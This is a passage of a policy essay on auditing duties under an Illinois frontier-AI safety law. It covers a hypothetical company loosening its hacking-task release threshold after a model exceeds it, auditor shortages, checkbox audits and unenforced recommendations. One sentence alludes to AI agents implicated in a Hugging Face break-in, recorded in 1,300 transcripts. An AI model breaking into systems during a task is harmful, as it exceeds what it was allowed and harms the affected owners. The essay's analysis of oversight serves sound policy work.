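A company can also change its promises. Suppose Larkspur has said it will hold back any model that completes more than 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and its next model completes 12.5%. It could raise the limit to 20%, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days. Auditors might then find that it had complied. The change would at least be public, and the auditors could note that Larkspur made it just after seeing the test results. A better rule would apply the old framework to any model the company had already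 begun to test.

A framework must cover the required subjects, so it can't be completely empty, and auditors must examine how the company implements it. But a yearly compliance audit doesn't replace an investigation. After the Hugging Face break-in, Illinois auditors could have asked whether OpenAI had followed its own procedures for controlling models in internal use. They would have had no particular duty to read 1,300 transcripts or work out why the agents behaved as they did.

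#### Too few auditors by 2028

It is unclear who will do the audits. One person interviewed for Zeff's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* expected companies to be able to use the Big Four accounting firms, and thought they might also turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, such as METR, Transluce and AVERI. AVERI is an unlikely choice because it doesn't sell audits.

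There should be enough auditors by 2028 for shallow audits, but probably not for deep ones. If ten companies each need an audit every year, and each audit takes twelve people four months, the total is 40 person-years of work a year. The organisations that specialise in testing frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff at the end of 2025, most of whom have other work, but accounting firms could supply many of the people who review documents and controls. If each audit took a full year, as a thorough AAL-2 audit might, the total would be 120 person-years and the shortage would be serious.

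The competence rule makes shallow audits more likely. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who know about frontier AI safety, a requirement an accounting firm could meet by hiring a few subcontractors. Illinois has no accreditation scheme for these auditors and no body like the PCAOB to inspect their work.

Six of the companies will get some practice before the Illinois duty begins, because they have promised the White House to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, a year earlier. If they let those auditors publish their methods, other firms could learn from the methods before the duty begins.

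#### Will companies change anything?

In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worries that companies can point to their red teaming, risk assessments and audits without making anybody safer. Bogen fears "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence" and wants rigorous investigations that reveal real risks and change how companies behave.

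The Illinois law clearly falls short of that standard. Auditors must recommend improvements where they find a material departure from the rules, but the company doesn't have to adopt them or explain why it hasn't. The company might do so anyway, because the attorney general can read the published report and sue over a broken promise. But if the auditors find that Larkspur faithfully followed a poor framework, there is no departure, so the law doesn't require them to recommend improvements.

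Illinois could fix part of this by making companies reply publicly to each recommendation and having the next year's auditor check what the companies did. For example, if Larkspur's auditors said its head of safety needed more than a few hours to review a release, the next report would show whether the late-night approvals had stopped.
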